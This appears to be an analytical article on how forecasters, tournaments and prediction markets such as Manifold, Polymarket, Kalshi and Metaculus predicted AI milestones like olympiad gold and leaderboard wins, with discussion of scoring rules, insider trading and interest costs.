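The best-paid forecasters gave the lowest probabilities. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that in the 2022 tournament on existential risk, superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of winning olympiad gold by 2025, and experts gave it 8.6%.

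Alexander Wei, who led OpenAI's gold-medal project, had also been a pessimist. According to *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold* (2025), Wei was Steinhardt's doctoral student in 2021 when Steinhardt asked him to forecast AI's progress in mathematics by July 2025. Wei predicted a score of 30% on MATH and thought everyone else was too optimistic.

### What moved the prices

In July 2024, an online article reported that DeepMind had reached silver-medal level. Its publisher soon retracted it, but DeepMind then confirmed the result. The price on Manifold's *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad* rose 20 points around the time of the article and 30 around the time of DeepMind's confirmation. It was around 70% at the time and reached 85% in early 2025, after OpenAI released o3-mini.

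It then fell by about half. In late March, researchers tested leading language models on the 2025 US olympiad, whose problems also require full proofs, and every model scored below 5%. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored about 25% a few days later, but traders remained doubtful. A smaller market that counted only the 2025 contest, Manifold's *Will an AI win a gold medal on International Math Olympiad*, shows the decline:

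| Traders so far | Price |
|---|---|
| 52 | 77% |
| 142 | 69% |
| 216 | 52% |
| 294 | 44% |
| 329 | 43% |

The price was most accurate when the crowd was smallest. This isn't evidence that small crowds forecast better, because only the later traders had seen the poor test results.

By one trader's account, the market price for an AI gold medal was still about 50% a week before OpenAI's announcement, then fell to about 26% because no laboratory had said it was trying for one. Meanwhile, the best public model scored about 31% on the new olympiad problems, against the 83% needed for gold, and xAI's Grok 4 scored 11.9%.

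Both pieces of news were weak evidence about the event. The laboratories had stronger models than the public ones, and Google had already claimed 49% on the US olympiad for Deep Think, a version of Gemini it had not yet released. Laboratories also had no reason to announce an attempt in advance, and DeepMind had agreed to wait for the olympiad's organisers before publishing. Traders probably knew both things in general, but they based their prices on the public models.

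OpenAI's announcement lifted the main Manifold market to 93%. It later resolved "yes", with Christiano's agreement.

### Who had to grade the proofs

OpenAI did not enter the olympiad. According to Axios' *Google and OpenAI are vying for top AI mathlete* (2025), it ran its model on the 2025 problems itself, and the olympiad certified Google's result. Three former medallists graded OpenAI's proofs and agreed on every score, while the olympiad's coordinators graded Google's.

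Maginative's *Gemini with Deep Think achieves gold at International Math Olympiad* (2025) quotes Thang Luong, a researcher on the rival team at DeepMind, who objected that nobody could claim a medal without the organisers' private marking guideline, and that losing a single point would reduce the score, which was exactly on the gold cutoff, to silver. The mathematician Terence Tao declined to comment on any self-reported result whose method the company had not disclosed beforehand. He pointed out that extra time, hints or choosing the best of many attempts can turn a failing team into a winning one.

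Christiano had written rules for what would count before the contest. Each answer had to be fully correct to earn credit, and the system had to finish each day's problems in 4.5 hours. Christiano expected companies to grade their own work and would accept the grades if they looked defensible. OpenAI's result was probably enough under these rules, although one reader of the bet thought it did not count yet. Google's officially graded score meant the bet no longer depended on OpenAI's result.

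Other markets had rules that excluded both results. Polymarket's contract was on whether "any AI" would win gold by the end of 2025, but it was settled by the IMO Grand Challenge and the AIMO Prize. The first requires a system whose code is public before the contest, and the second also rewards openly shared models. Neither OpenAI nor Google had released its system. Struct, a site that tracks Polymarket trades, shows "yes" shares selling for 0.1 cents each in the contract's last trades. A trader who correctly predicted the July results and held "yes" to the end would have lost nearly all the money they had put in.

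Kalshi's *AI wins IMO gold medal this year?* named similar judges. Its price was 30 cents at some point in spring or early summer 2025. Around then, a Manifold trader noticed that the real-money markets were at about 30% and Manifold at about 70%. Another replied that the real-money questions were probably about open-source AI. If so, the 40-point gap is weak evidence of whether real-money or play-money markets forecast better.

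Metaculus' question also requires an open-source AI, so the July results did not settle it. In November 2025 it was still open.

Even the main Manifold market was ambiguously worded. Its title was "by 2025" until July 2024, when its creator changed it to "by the end of 2025". Christiano's version of the bet required a system built before the olympiad, while Yudkowsky had spoken of the capability existing by the end of the year. Traders with thousands in play money at stake argued over whether a good score on the 2024 problems would count, until Christiano said that only the 2025 contest did. Manifold had also opened a version with real prizes, but cancelled it in December 2024 because the rules were not good enough for a market with real prizes.

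### Crowd size, money and knowledge

The table gives the last known forecast before the result for each market or question on the olympiad. The forecasts do not all come from the same day.

| Question | People | Amount traded | Forecast of gold by the end of 2025 | Did the July scores count? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manifold, the bet | about 2,900 | about 5 million in play money | 45% | Yes |
| Manifold, 2025 contest only | 329 | 290,000 in play money | 43% | Yes, under its rules |
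| Polymarket | 929 | about $1 million | No record from July | No, judging by the final price |
| Kalshi | Not published | $88,019 | 30% | Doubtful |
| Metaculus, open-source AI | 286 | None | about 40% | No |

The Metaculus figure of about 40% by the end of 2025 is an estimate, based on a straight line between the crowd's 25% chance of gold before 14 March 2025 and its median date of 12 June 2026. The olympiad takes place only in July, so a smooth curve over dates was an awkward way to enter this forecast, and the median fell between two contests.

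The two Manifold markets are the best test of crowd size because their rules were similar. One had about nine times as many traders as the other and seventeen times as much volume, but their prices were two points apart. Both crowds saw the same news, and many of the same people probably traded in both markets.

Small Metaculus crowds did not do obviously worse either. On a question about gold from a publicly available language model, 15 forecasters had a median of 21 November 2025. On a question about the informatics olympiad, a programming contest, 41 forecasters had a median of 28 November 2025, and the question resolved to 3 February 2025, ten months earlier. The first question led to a dispute on Manifold over the market *Will an AI publicly accessible before IMO 2025 get the gold medal*. After the olympiad, researchers got Gemini 2.5 Pro to solve five of the problems using an elaborate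 series of prompts, but the market's creator did not accept results from a prompting method that could depend on knowing the solutions. The creator promised that if the same method won gold in 2026, every "yes" bettor would get back twice what they would have won.

Financial incentives did not lead to earlier forecasts. In 2022, Manifold's play-money traders were the most optimistic, two people betting for credit were second or close to it, and superforecasters, who had the best terms, were far less optimistic. It is hard to say how much of Manifold's early optimism was insight. Its users follow AI closely, but one person had moved the price by 18 points, and having to tie up play money for three years discouraged others from correcting it.

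Knowledge of the subject helped a little. The tournament's experts gave an AI gold medal nearly four times the probability that the superforecasters did, and they also forecast more progress on the benchmarks. But Christiano, who had competed in the olympiad as a student and knew AI research well, gave only 8%. Before the result, Christiano blamed the low figure on a habit of overrating how hard one's own field is and on Yudkowsky having picked the prediction they disagreed about most.

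### What one outcome can show about a forecaster

AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) records Yudkowsky's forecast as a "hit", although someone who gives an event a 16% chance expects it not to happen. The log score is better for comparing the forecasts from 2022. The last column shows what each would have scored if no AI had won gold.

| Forecaster | Chance of gold by 2025 | Log score after gold | Log score if there had been none |
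|---|---|---|---|
| Manifold, after the early sale | 40% | −0.92 | −0.51 |
| Yudkowsky | 16% | −1.83 | −0.17 |
| Tournament experts | 8.6% | −2.45 | −0.09 |
| Christiano | 8% | −2.53 | −0.08 |
| Tournament superforecasters | 2.3% | −3.77 | −0.02 |

The last column has exactly the reverse order. On a single yes/no question, whoever gave the highest probability scores best if the event happens, and someone who gave every milestone 99% would have beaten everyone in the table.

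If the true chance of gold was 16%, exactly Yudkowsky's number, Christiano would still have won the bet 84% of the time. On questions like this one, a forecaster who says 16% gains an average of 0.034 in natural-log score per question over one who says 8%, while luck typically shifts the gap on each question by 0.29. The expected lead would reach twice the typical effect of luck after about 280 independent questions. Christiano had at first suggested that people who trusted both men equally should trust Yudkowsky twice as much after a gold medal. He withdrew that advice because neither man had thought very carefully about the question.

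The result distinguishes better between forecasts that were far apart. A gold medal was 17 times as likely under Manifold's 40% forecast as under the superforecasters' 2.3%, and if 40% was right, about 15 such questions would be enough to tell the two forecasts apart. The superforecasters had also forecast too low on MATH and MMLU, so the medal adds to a pattern of underestimates.

The medal also depended on which problems the organisers chose. Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025) argues that the five solved problems were no harder than ones AI could already solve, and that the sixth was much harder than anything AI had solved. With one more hard problem among the first five, the same models would have scored around 28, and every "no" forecast would have looked right. Before the contest, Epoch AI's *What will the IMO tell us about AI math capabilities?* (2025) had called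 medals a "fickle" measure, since the cutoff depends only on how the human contestants do.

Christiano also gave a 4% chance that an AI would solve the hardest problem at any olympiad up to 2025. No AI solved the sixth problem in 2025, so that forecast did well. The same forecast extended to 2026 would have done badly, since Planned Obsolescence reports that several AI systems got a perfect 42 at the July 2026 olympiad. Ajeya Cotra, who writes Planned Obsolescence, had given an 80% chance that January that an AI would solve the hardest 2026 problem.

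### The Millennium Prize problems

AI solved its first Millennium Prize problem in September 2026, when OpenAI published a solution to the one about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move.

The largest crowd to make a similar forecast was a group of more than 1,000 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences, surveyed in December 2024. According to Todd, their median date for AI solving a long-standing open problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, was about 2054, some 28 years after the first solution came.

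A median date does not show how likely the researchers thought an early solution was. If the chance of a solution were the same every year and the cumulative chance reached 50% after 30 years, the yearly chance would be about 2.3%, and the chance of a solution by September 2026 would be about 4%. That would give a log score of about −3.2, nearly as bad as the superforecasters' on the olympiad. The chance may have been higher in the early years, since some respondents must have expected a solution soon, but the survey would score well only if the assumption of a constant chance were badly wrong.

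Todd, who was on the LEAP expert panel, gave a 7% chance by December 2027. He had expected FrontierMath scores to rise more slowly, and thought there might be a wide gap between solving hard problems with known answers and finding something new. The second view was plausible at the time, and probably common, because nearly every test of AI in mathematics used problems that somebody had already solved. Cotra was similarly cautious in January 2026, when she gave a 20% chance that an AI would write a paper fit for a top mathematics or theoretical computer science journal by the end of the year. By August she judged that AI had done this in spirit, though others doubted that it could explain its results well enough to write the paper alone.

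Todd names Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, as one of the few people who predicted AI's recent progress on open problems. Schmidt made the forecast in July 2025, and the AI critic Gary Marcus called it "pure fantasy". Neither man was forecasting as part of a crowd, and when thousands of people make predictions, it is easy to find one afterwards who was right.

There seems to be no record of a market price on the Millennium problems from before September 2026. Metaculus had a question on them, but it requires a system "operating independently" and publication in a peer-reviewed journal. Referees can take years to review a long proof, so forecasters who predicted the event correctly may wait as long for their score as the Metaculus forecasters waiting for an open-source olympiad gold.

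## Real-money markets on leading AI models and product launches

Polymarket's olympiad contract seems not to have paid out on the gold medals of July 2025, because its rules relied on two prizes for open systems. Most AI contracts on Kalshi and Polymarket are easier to settle. Some pay out if a named company has the top entry on a named leaderboard on a set date, and others if a company launches a product by a set date. But these contracts track competition between companies and their release schedules, and only indirectly what AI can do.

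### What the contracts pay for

Kalshi's market on which company will have the best AI on 31 December 2026 had $8.72 million in trades by 14 August, according to Lance!'s *Mercado de previsão sobre quem vai dominar a IA em 2026* (2026), a guide in a Brazilian sports newspaper. Traders gave Anthropic's Claude 66.2%, OpenAI's ChatGPT 14.5% and xAI's Grok 9.4%. Kalshi takes the winner from LM Arena, a website where visitors see answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. The site turns the votes into one score per model with the Bradley–Terry method, a relative of the Elo ratings in chess. On the chess scale, the chance that a voter prefers model A to model B is

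1 / (1 + 10^((score of B − score of A)/400))

A lead of 10 points therefore means winning about 51.4% of the votes, which is enough for first place and a full payout. The formula uses only the difference between two scores, so adding 100 points to every model's score would not change the predicted vote shares. If all the companies improved at the same pace, or all stopped improving, the contracts would be worth the same.

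Polymarket also lists contracts on reaching a given score, which are somewhat closer to forecasts of ability, but hardly anyone trades them. Struct's *Will any AI model reach 1560 Coding Arena Score* shows 29 traders and $1,151 in volume by June 2026, less than a seven-thousandth of the money in Kalshi's market. A similar contract for a score of 1600 had $209 on offer in late April, and Orrery's *Will any AI model reach 1600 Coding Arena Score* reports a gap of 53.7 cents between the best offers to buy and sell. Its displayed probability of 50% would be the midpoint between offers of about 23 and 77 cents, so it is almost no evidence of what traders believed.

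Launch contracts depend on the decisions of companies and sometimes governments. On 12 June 2026, US export controls forced Anthropic to withdraw Claude Fable 5, its most advanced model for general use, three days after announcing it. A week later, Struct's *Will Z.ai have the best AI model* listed contracts on when US customers would regain access. Traders put the chance at 23% for 22 June, 58% for 26 June and 71% for 1 July. Anthropic restored the model on 1 July. These forecasts were useful to customers, but they concerned the outcome of a negotiation with officials.

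Someone still has to apply the rules, though a leaderboard leaves them less to decide. At Kalshi, one employee enters the outcome, a second decides independently, and an AI agent called Harrison compares both decisions with its own, according to The Paypers' *Kalshi builds internal AI agent for its contracts*. Harrison runs on Claude, and Kalshi sells contracts on whether Claude will be the leading model. Large payouts can depend on exact wording. Kalshi settled a contract on whether a Netflix executive would say "Warner Bros" as "no" after the executive said "Warner Brothers". On Polymarket, holders of a cryptocurrency called UMA vote on disputed outcomes, and voters on the losing side forfeit currency to the winners.

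Similar contracts on different platforms aren't necessarily equivalent. In March 2026, Prediction Hunt's comparison page *Which AI company will have the best coding model* matched a Kalshi contract with a Polymarket one and averaged the two into a 37.8% chance for Anthropic. The Kalshi contract settles on LiveBench, a coding benchmark. The Polymarket contract resolves to the first company to reach 1550 on LM Arena's general text leaderboard, which isn't about coding, and it could be decided months before December.

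### Kalshi's contract on the LiveBench coding average

The Kalshi contract in that comparison pays $1 if the named company has the highest "Coding Average" on LiveBench at 10 a.m. Eastern time on 31 December 2026. The average combines code generation and code completion tasks, and LiveBench's makers regularly rewrite the questions so that models can't score well by memorising answers. Kalshi ignores any revision after the deadline.

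In late August, 商傳媒's *AI編碼模型王座爭奪戰 Kalshi與專家對冠軍看法分歧* (2026), a Taiwanese summary of foreign reports, gave these standings:

| Company | Best model | Score | Place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude Fable 5 | 85.99 | 1 |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.6 Sol | 83.94 | 2 |
| Abacus.AI | Smaug-Agentic | 82.47 | 5 |
| Moonshot AI | Kimi K3 | 81.45 | 9 |
| Google | Gemini 3.7 Flash | 78.89 | 16 |

Buyers were offering nearly 60 cents for Anthropic, while a panel of eight gave median forecasts of 35.0% for Anthropic and 36.7% for OpenAI. 商傳媒 describes the panel as an "AI panel" of experts from different fields but doesn't name them. The forecasts may have come from software or been rescaled, because the median of eight whole-number forecasts always ends in .0 or .5, and 36.7 does not.

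An earlier AI-generated forecast, made in June by FutureSearch, a startup that sells such forecasts, also gave Anthropic a smaller chance than traders did. The June prices come from *Which AI company will have the best coding model*, a page where users of the Solflare cryptocurrency wallet can trade the same contract.

| Source | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Kalshi traders, June | 62% | 31% |
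| FutureSearch, June | 44% | 39% |
| Kalshi traders, late August | near 60% | not reported |
| Panel of eight, late August | 35.0% | 36.7% |

When FutureSearch made its forecast, OpenAI held the top two places on LiveBench and Anthropic's best model was 1.5 points behind. By late August, Anthropic led by 2 points, but its price was about the same. This was probably because Anthropic had already announced Fable 5 by June, and traders then expected it to take first place once LiveBench listed it.

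Seven of the eight panel members thought the biggest uncertainty was whether OpenAI would release a GPT-5.6 model in Codex, its line of programming models. Their view was reasonable because GPT-5.2 Codex, a much older model, was only 0.3 points behind GPT-5.6 Sol, so a Codex version of the newer model could plausibly gain the 2 points that OpenAI needed. OpenAI had also won Polymarket's contract on the same LiveBench average at the end of 2025. Google was the only other company that had ever led the ranking, but AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026) noted that in mid-August it still had not launched its overdue Gemini 3.5 Pro.

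When buyers were paying 60 cents, anyone who trusted the panel could have taken the other side for about 40 cents, a position worth 65 cents according to the panel's forecast. An expected profit of 25 cents on 40 is large enough to attract traders, so either few of them believed the panel or the buyers wanted very few contracts. Traders had good reasons to doubt the panel, including that they didn't know who was on it.

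Kalshi also listed only nine companies, and if an unlisted one finishes first, all nine contracts pay nothing. The panel gave this a 9.5% chance. Abacus.AI, which had no contract, shows how it could happen. It trained Moonshot's Kimi K3 further and got a higher score than Moonshot's own version.

Traders in June seem to have ignored that possibility, because the prices of the top three companies alone added up to 99 cents. Someone who bet against all three would have paid 38 + 69 + 94 cents, or $2.01. If one of the three wins, two of the bets pay and the trader loses a cent. If any other company wins, all three pay and the trader gains 99 cents. With a 9.5% chance of an outsider, the expected profit is 0.095 × 99 − 0.905 × 1, or about 8.5 cents. That is a return of roughly 4% before fees over about half a year, assuming the displayed prices were available, so a trader who was right that the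 prices were too high could expect to earn hardly more than in a savings account.

Nobody was bidding on the DeepSeek, Alibaba or Baidu contracts. Perhaps everyone just put those companies' chances below 1%, but without bids, holders could not sell.

### A month, a week and a day before settlement

Polymarket runs a new "best AI model" market for the end of each month. PredictMarketCap (2026), a site that compares odds, recorded prices for two of these markets on 24 March, and listings from Struct and Orrery add later ones. Anthropic was the favourite each time.

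| Market settles | Price taken | Time left | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of March 2026 | 24 March | 1 week | 96.9% |
| End of April 2026 | about 26 April | 4 days | 91% |
| End of June 2026 | 24 March | 14 weeks | 56.7% |
| End of June 2026 | 12 June | 18 days | 89% |
| End of June 2026 | 19 June | 11 days | 96% |

Even if all of these favourites won, traders would deserve little credit for the late prices, because anyone who looked up the current leader would have named the same company. New models don't appear every week, and the leader usually stays the same until one does. Only the 14-week price required a view about the future, and traders were far less sure that day.

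That price was also rather imprecise. The June prices for Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI added up to 116.4%, although only one company can win. A trader who could sell one share of each at those prices would collect $1.16 and owe at most $1. Traders usually take such profits quickly, so some of the displayed prices were probably midpoints between widely separated buy and sell offers, and nobody could trade at them. Scaling the four prices down to add up to 100% would put Anthropic at 49% instead of 57%.

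The June price for Anthropic having the "best AI model" rose from 89% to 96% in the week after the company withdrew Fable 5, its most advanced model. The withdrawal did not hurt Anthropic's chances because its older models had been enough to make it the favourite in March and April. Traders exchanged about $400,000 on the Anthropic contract that week, bringing the total to $2.26 million.

Prices could also move sharply within a day. When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, traders misread a ranking site and overrated GPT-5's chances, according to Hindustan Times' *Gamblers Now Bet on AI Models Like Racehorses* (2025). Foster McCoy, a day trader, noticed the mistake and put $4,500 on Google's Gemini at around 40 cents. Other traders followed, and he sold at 87 cents within hours. The article says he made $10,000, but at those prices that is about what he received for the contracts, and his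 profit would be nearer $5,300. The same month, a burst of posts by Elon Musk sent the price of xAI's Grok up more than 500%, but it soon fell nearly all the way back.

McCoy's trade shows that traders can earn more by correcting errors in markets with more money. AI contracts drew about $20 million in trades across the platforms that month, and a 47-cent error in a popular contract was worth thousands of dollars to a trader who spotted it. In the earlier example of a small market, correcting a 30-point error earned an expected $19.

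### Whether heavily traded markets forecast better

Asterisk's comparison of Kalshi and Polymarket found that higher trading volume was associated with greater accuracy only in markets lasting 90 days or more. A 2026 working paper on Polymarket, posted on the research repository SSRN, similarly found that prices were accurate and unbiased on average, and that above a certain volume, more trading was not associated with greater accuracy.

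In a market with an order book, prices can reflect news even when nobody trades, because people can change their offers. If one trader offers to buy at 59 cents and another to sell at 61, and both raise their offers by ten cents after some news, the price has changed but the volume is still zero. Volume also measures how much people disagree or gamble, as well as how much they know.

Below the threshold, thin trading probably does make prices less accurate. Lightning Rod, which sells forecasting models, left low-volume questions out of a test on Polymarket because it considered their prices less accurate. Its *Foresight-32B beats frontier LLMs on live Polymarket predictions* gives no figures to support this, and the company had a product to promote. The same page also points out that most Polymarket prices are very close to 0 or 100%, often because the event has in effect been decided but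 the market hasn't closed, so a study that includes those prices will report excellent accuracy for any platform.

Volume is also a poor guide to how much attention a contract got. Accrue's *Which company will have the best AI model for coding* shows $4.4 million in trades across the 18 contracts of Polymarket's LiveBench market for the end of 2025. Only $575,000 was on OpenAI, the winner, while the contracts on Alibaba and Z.ai, which finished worthless, had $1.1 million and $1.0 million. Much of that volume probably came from people buying "no" at about 99 cents to earn the last cent, which adds nearly a dollar of volume per share but no information about who will win.

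Platform-wide results may not carry over to AI either, since sport makes up more than 85% of Kalshi's volume. HR NEWS's *Betting on the Ballot* (2026) describes a study by the Campaign for Accountability, a watchdog group, of Kalshi's odds on the day before 645 US primary elections. In the competitive races, underdogs won about 30% more often than the odds implied, so a candidate at 20% would have won about 26% of the time. The group campaigns on the subject and decided for itself which races were competitive. Still, the result suggests that a platform can be well calibrated overall but overprice favourites in one category, which could affect AI leaderboard markets because they always have a favourite.

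The results of AI traders are an indirect test of how good the prices are. *Prediction Arena* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gave six leading models $10,000 each to trade on Kalshi for 57 days, and all six lost between 16% and 31%. FutureSearch's specialised system, however, gained 6% on $100,000 there over the summer.

### People who already know the answer

In February 2026, OpenAI fired an employee for using confidential information to trade on prediction markets. Tech Times' *OpenAI Fires Employee Over Alleged Polymarket Insider Trading* (2026) reports that the company did not disclose the employee's name or trades. Polymarket accounts use pseudonyms, but every trade is public, and the analytics firm Unusual Whales analyzed them for WIRED. It flagged 77 positions in 60 wallets as suspicious, all around OpenAI events such as the launches of GPT-5, the video generator Sora and the company's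 web browser. Hours before the browser's launch, 13 newly created wallets bet a total of more than $309,000. In November 2023, another new wallet made over $16,000 betting that Sam Altman would return as chief executive, then stopped trading.

The pattern around the browser is hard to explain by luck, because the wallets were new, the amounts averaged nearly $24,000 and the timing was exact. The pattern is weaker evidence about each of the other positions, since a search of thousands of accounts for well-timed bets will find some that were only lucky. No public evidence connects the dismissed employee to any of the 77 positions.

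A trader with inside knowledge can make a thin market accurate at the last minute without improving its forecasts for most of its life. Suppose a contract on whether a product will launch within six months stays at 30% for 180 days. Six hours before the launch, someone who knows about it buys until the price reaches 95%. The final price has a Brier score of 0.0025, close to the perfect score of zero. The average score over the whole period is 0.489, compared with 0.490 without the insider. Anyone using the market to plan would have seen a 30% forecast until the last six hours.

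Insiders have reasons to wait before betting. Companies may fix a launch date only a few weeks ahead and can still change it, and a large early bet ties up money and gives investigators more time to notice it. Someone who knows a model's benchmark scores could in principle make a price more accurate months ahead. A Hypermind forecaster who had learned GPT-4's score could have done this but chose not to.

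Kalshi forbids insider trading. Its LiveBench contract excludes employees of the organisation that supplies the result and anyone with important non-public information. An OpenAI engineer who knows whether a new Codex model is due by December therefore may not trade, although seven of the eight panel members thought this fact mattered most. Kalshi opened more than 200 investigations in 2025 and says it passed that number in the first three months of 2026, according to ABC News' *'Survival is at stake'* (2026). In May, prosecutors charged a Google employee with making over $1 million on Polymarket by using inside knowledge of what people were searching for.

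Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday* argues that insider trading can only make prices more accurate, so it is "bad for traders, but good for information-seekers". This is plainly right for the final hours of a launch market. Whether it holds in the months before that depends on how other traders react to the risk of trading against an insider.

In a standard model of trading, insiders widen the gap between buying and selling prices, which can keep careful outsiders from trading. Suppose an event is 50% likely, and one trader in ten knows whether it will happen. The other nine buy or sell at random. If the event is going to happen, 55% of orders are to buy, and if it isn't, 45% are. Anyone who sells to a buyer should therefore expect the event to happen 55% of the time, and has to charge at least 55 cents for a contract that pays $1 if it does. By the same reasoning, they can pay a seller no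 more than 45 cents. If three traders in ten are insiders, the prices become 65 and 35 cents. An outsider who thinks the chance is 60% can profit from buying at 55 cents but not at 65, so with more insiders the price doesn't reflect what that person knows.

Insiders may therefore make a market's prices more accurate on its last day but less accurate before then. Nobody seems to have measured which effect is larger for AI contracts. The earlier loss of accuracy matters more to someone who uses a spring price to plan for the autumn.

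Insider betting also raises objections unrelated to accuracy. Employers lose control of their secrets, and some insiders can change the outcome they have bet on, as could the three congressional candidates whom Kalshi suspended for betting on their own races. The television host Jeff Probst, whose show *Survivor* is filmed months before it airs, complained that the markets encourage people "to lie, cheat and steal".

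Outsiders can lawfully do some of the same work. Rishab Jain, a Harvard undergraduate, searches the source files of Google's apps and its public code for signs of a new Gemini model, because Google has to connect a model to many products before launching it. By August 2025, Jain had won $3,500 in about two months. These clues probably appear days or weeks before a launch, while the browser wallets traded in the final hours. Any profit goes to the person who did the research.

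### The price of a long wait

A trader with excellent information about 2028 may still have no reason to trade on it. Suppose a contract has a 97% chance of paying $1 in two years, and a safe investment earns 4% a year. A dollar in two years is worth 1/1.04², or 92.5 cents, today, so the contract is worth 0.97 × 92.5, or 89.7 cents. If the price is 90 cents, buying the contract returns about 3.8% a year on average, less than the safe investment. The price can therefore stay seven points below the true probability even if everyone knows about the gap.

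The waiting cost affects both sides of a bet. If p is the true chance and d is today's value of a future dollar, buying "yes" is profitable only when "yes" costs less than p × d, and buying "no" is profitable only when "yes" costs more than 1 − (1 − p) × d. Between those two prices, trading to correct an error loses money. The gap between them is 1 − d, whatever the probability.

| Time until the contract pays | Prices nobody gains by correcting, true chance 3% | Prices nobody gains by correcting, true chance 50% |
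|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 3.0 to 3.3 cents | 49.8 to 50.2 cents |
| 4 months | 3.0 to 4.3 cents | 49.4 to 50.6 cents |
| 1 year | 2.9 to 6.7 cents | 48.1 to 51.9 cents |
| 2 years | 2.8 to 10.3 cents | 46.2 to 53.8 cents |
| 5 years | 2.5 to 20.3 cents | 41.1 to 58.9 cents |

The distortion is worst for unlikely events. An AI milestone with a 3% chance of happening within five years could trade at 20 cents, nearly seven times what the odds justify, and someone certain of the 3% would still earn more from a savings account than from betting against it. Fees and the risk that a judge reads the rules differently let prices stray further. The LiveBench contract had only four months to run from late August, so the wait explains about one point of the 25-point gap between traders and the panel.

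A platform can remove most of the distortion by paying interest on open bets. Interest on idle cash doesn't help, because a trader gives it up by betting. Kalshi announced in 2024 that it would pay interest on open positions as well as cash, and Polymarket later introduced a similar payment on selected long-running markets. If a platform pays 3% when money earns 4% elsewhere, the gap on a two-year bet shrinks from 7.5 cents to 1.9 cents. Rates change, and a trader who doubts the platform will last five years will want more than the going rate.

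Interest in a question doesn't help if the question is hard to settle. Astral Codex Ten's wish list of such questions includes whether the AI bubble will pop, whether building larger models alone will lead to human-level AI, and whether AI will end up with goals its makers didn't intend. The blog suggests that platforms have little reason to work out rules for these questions while sports betting is booming.
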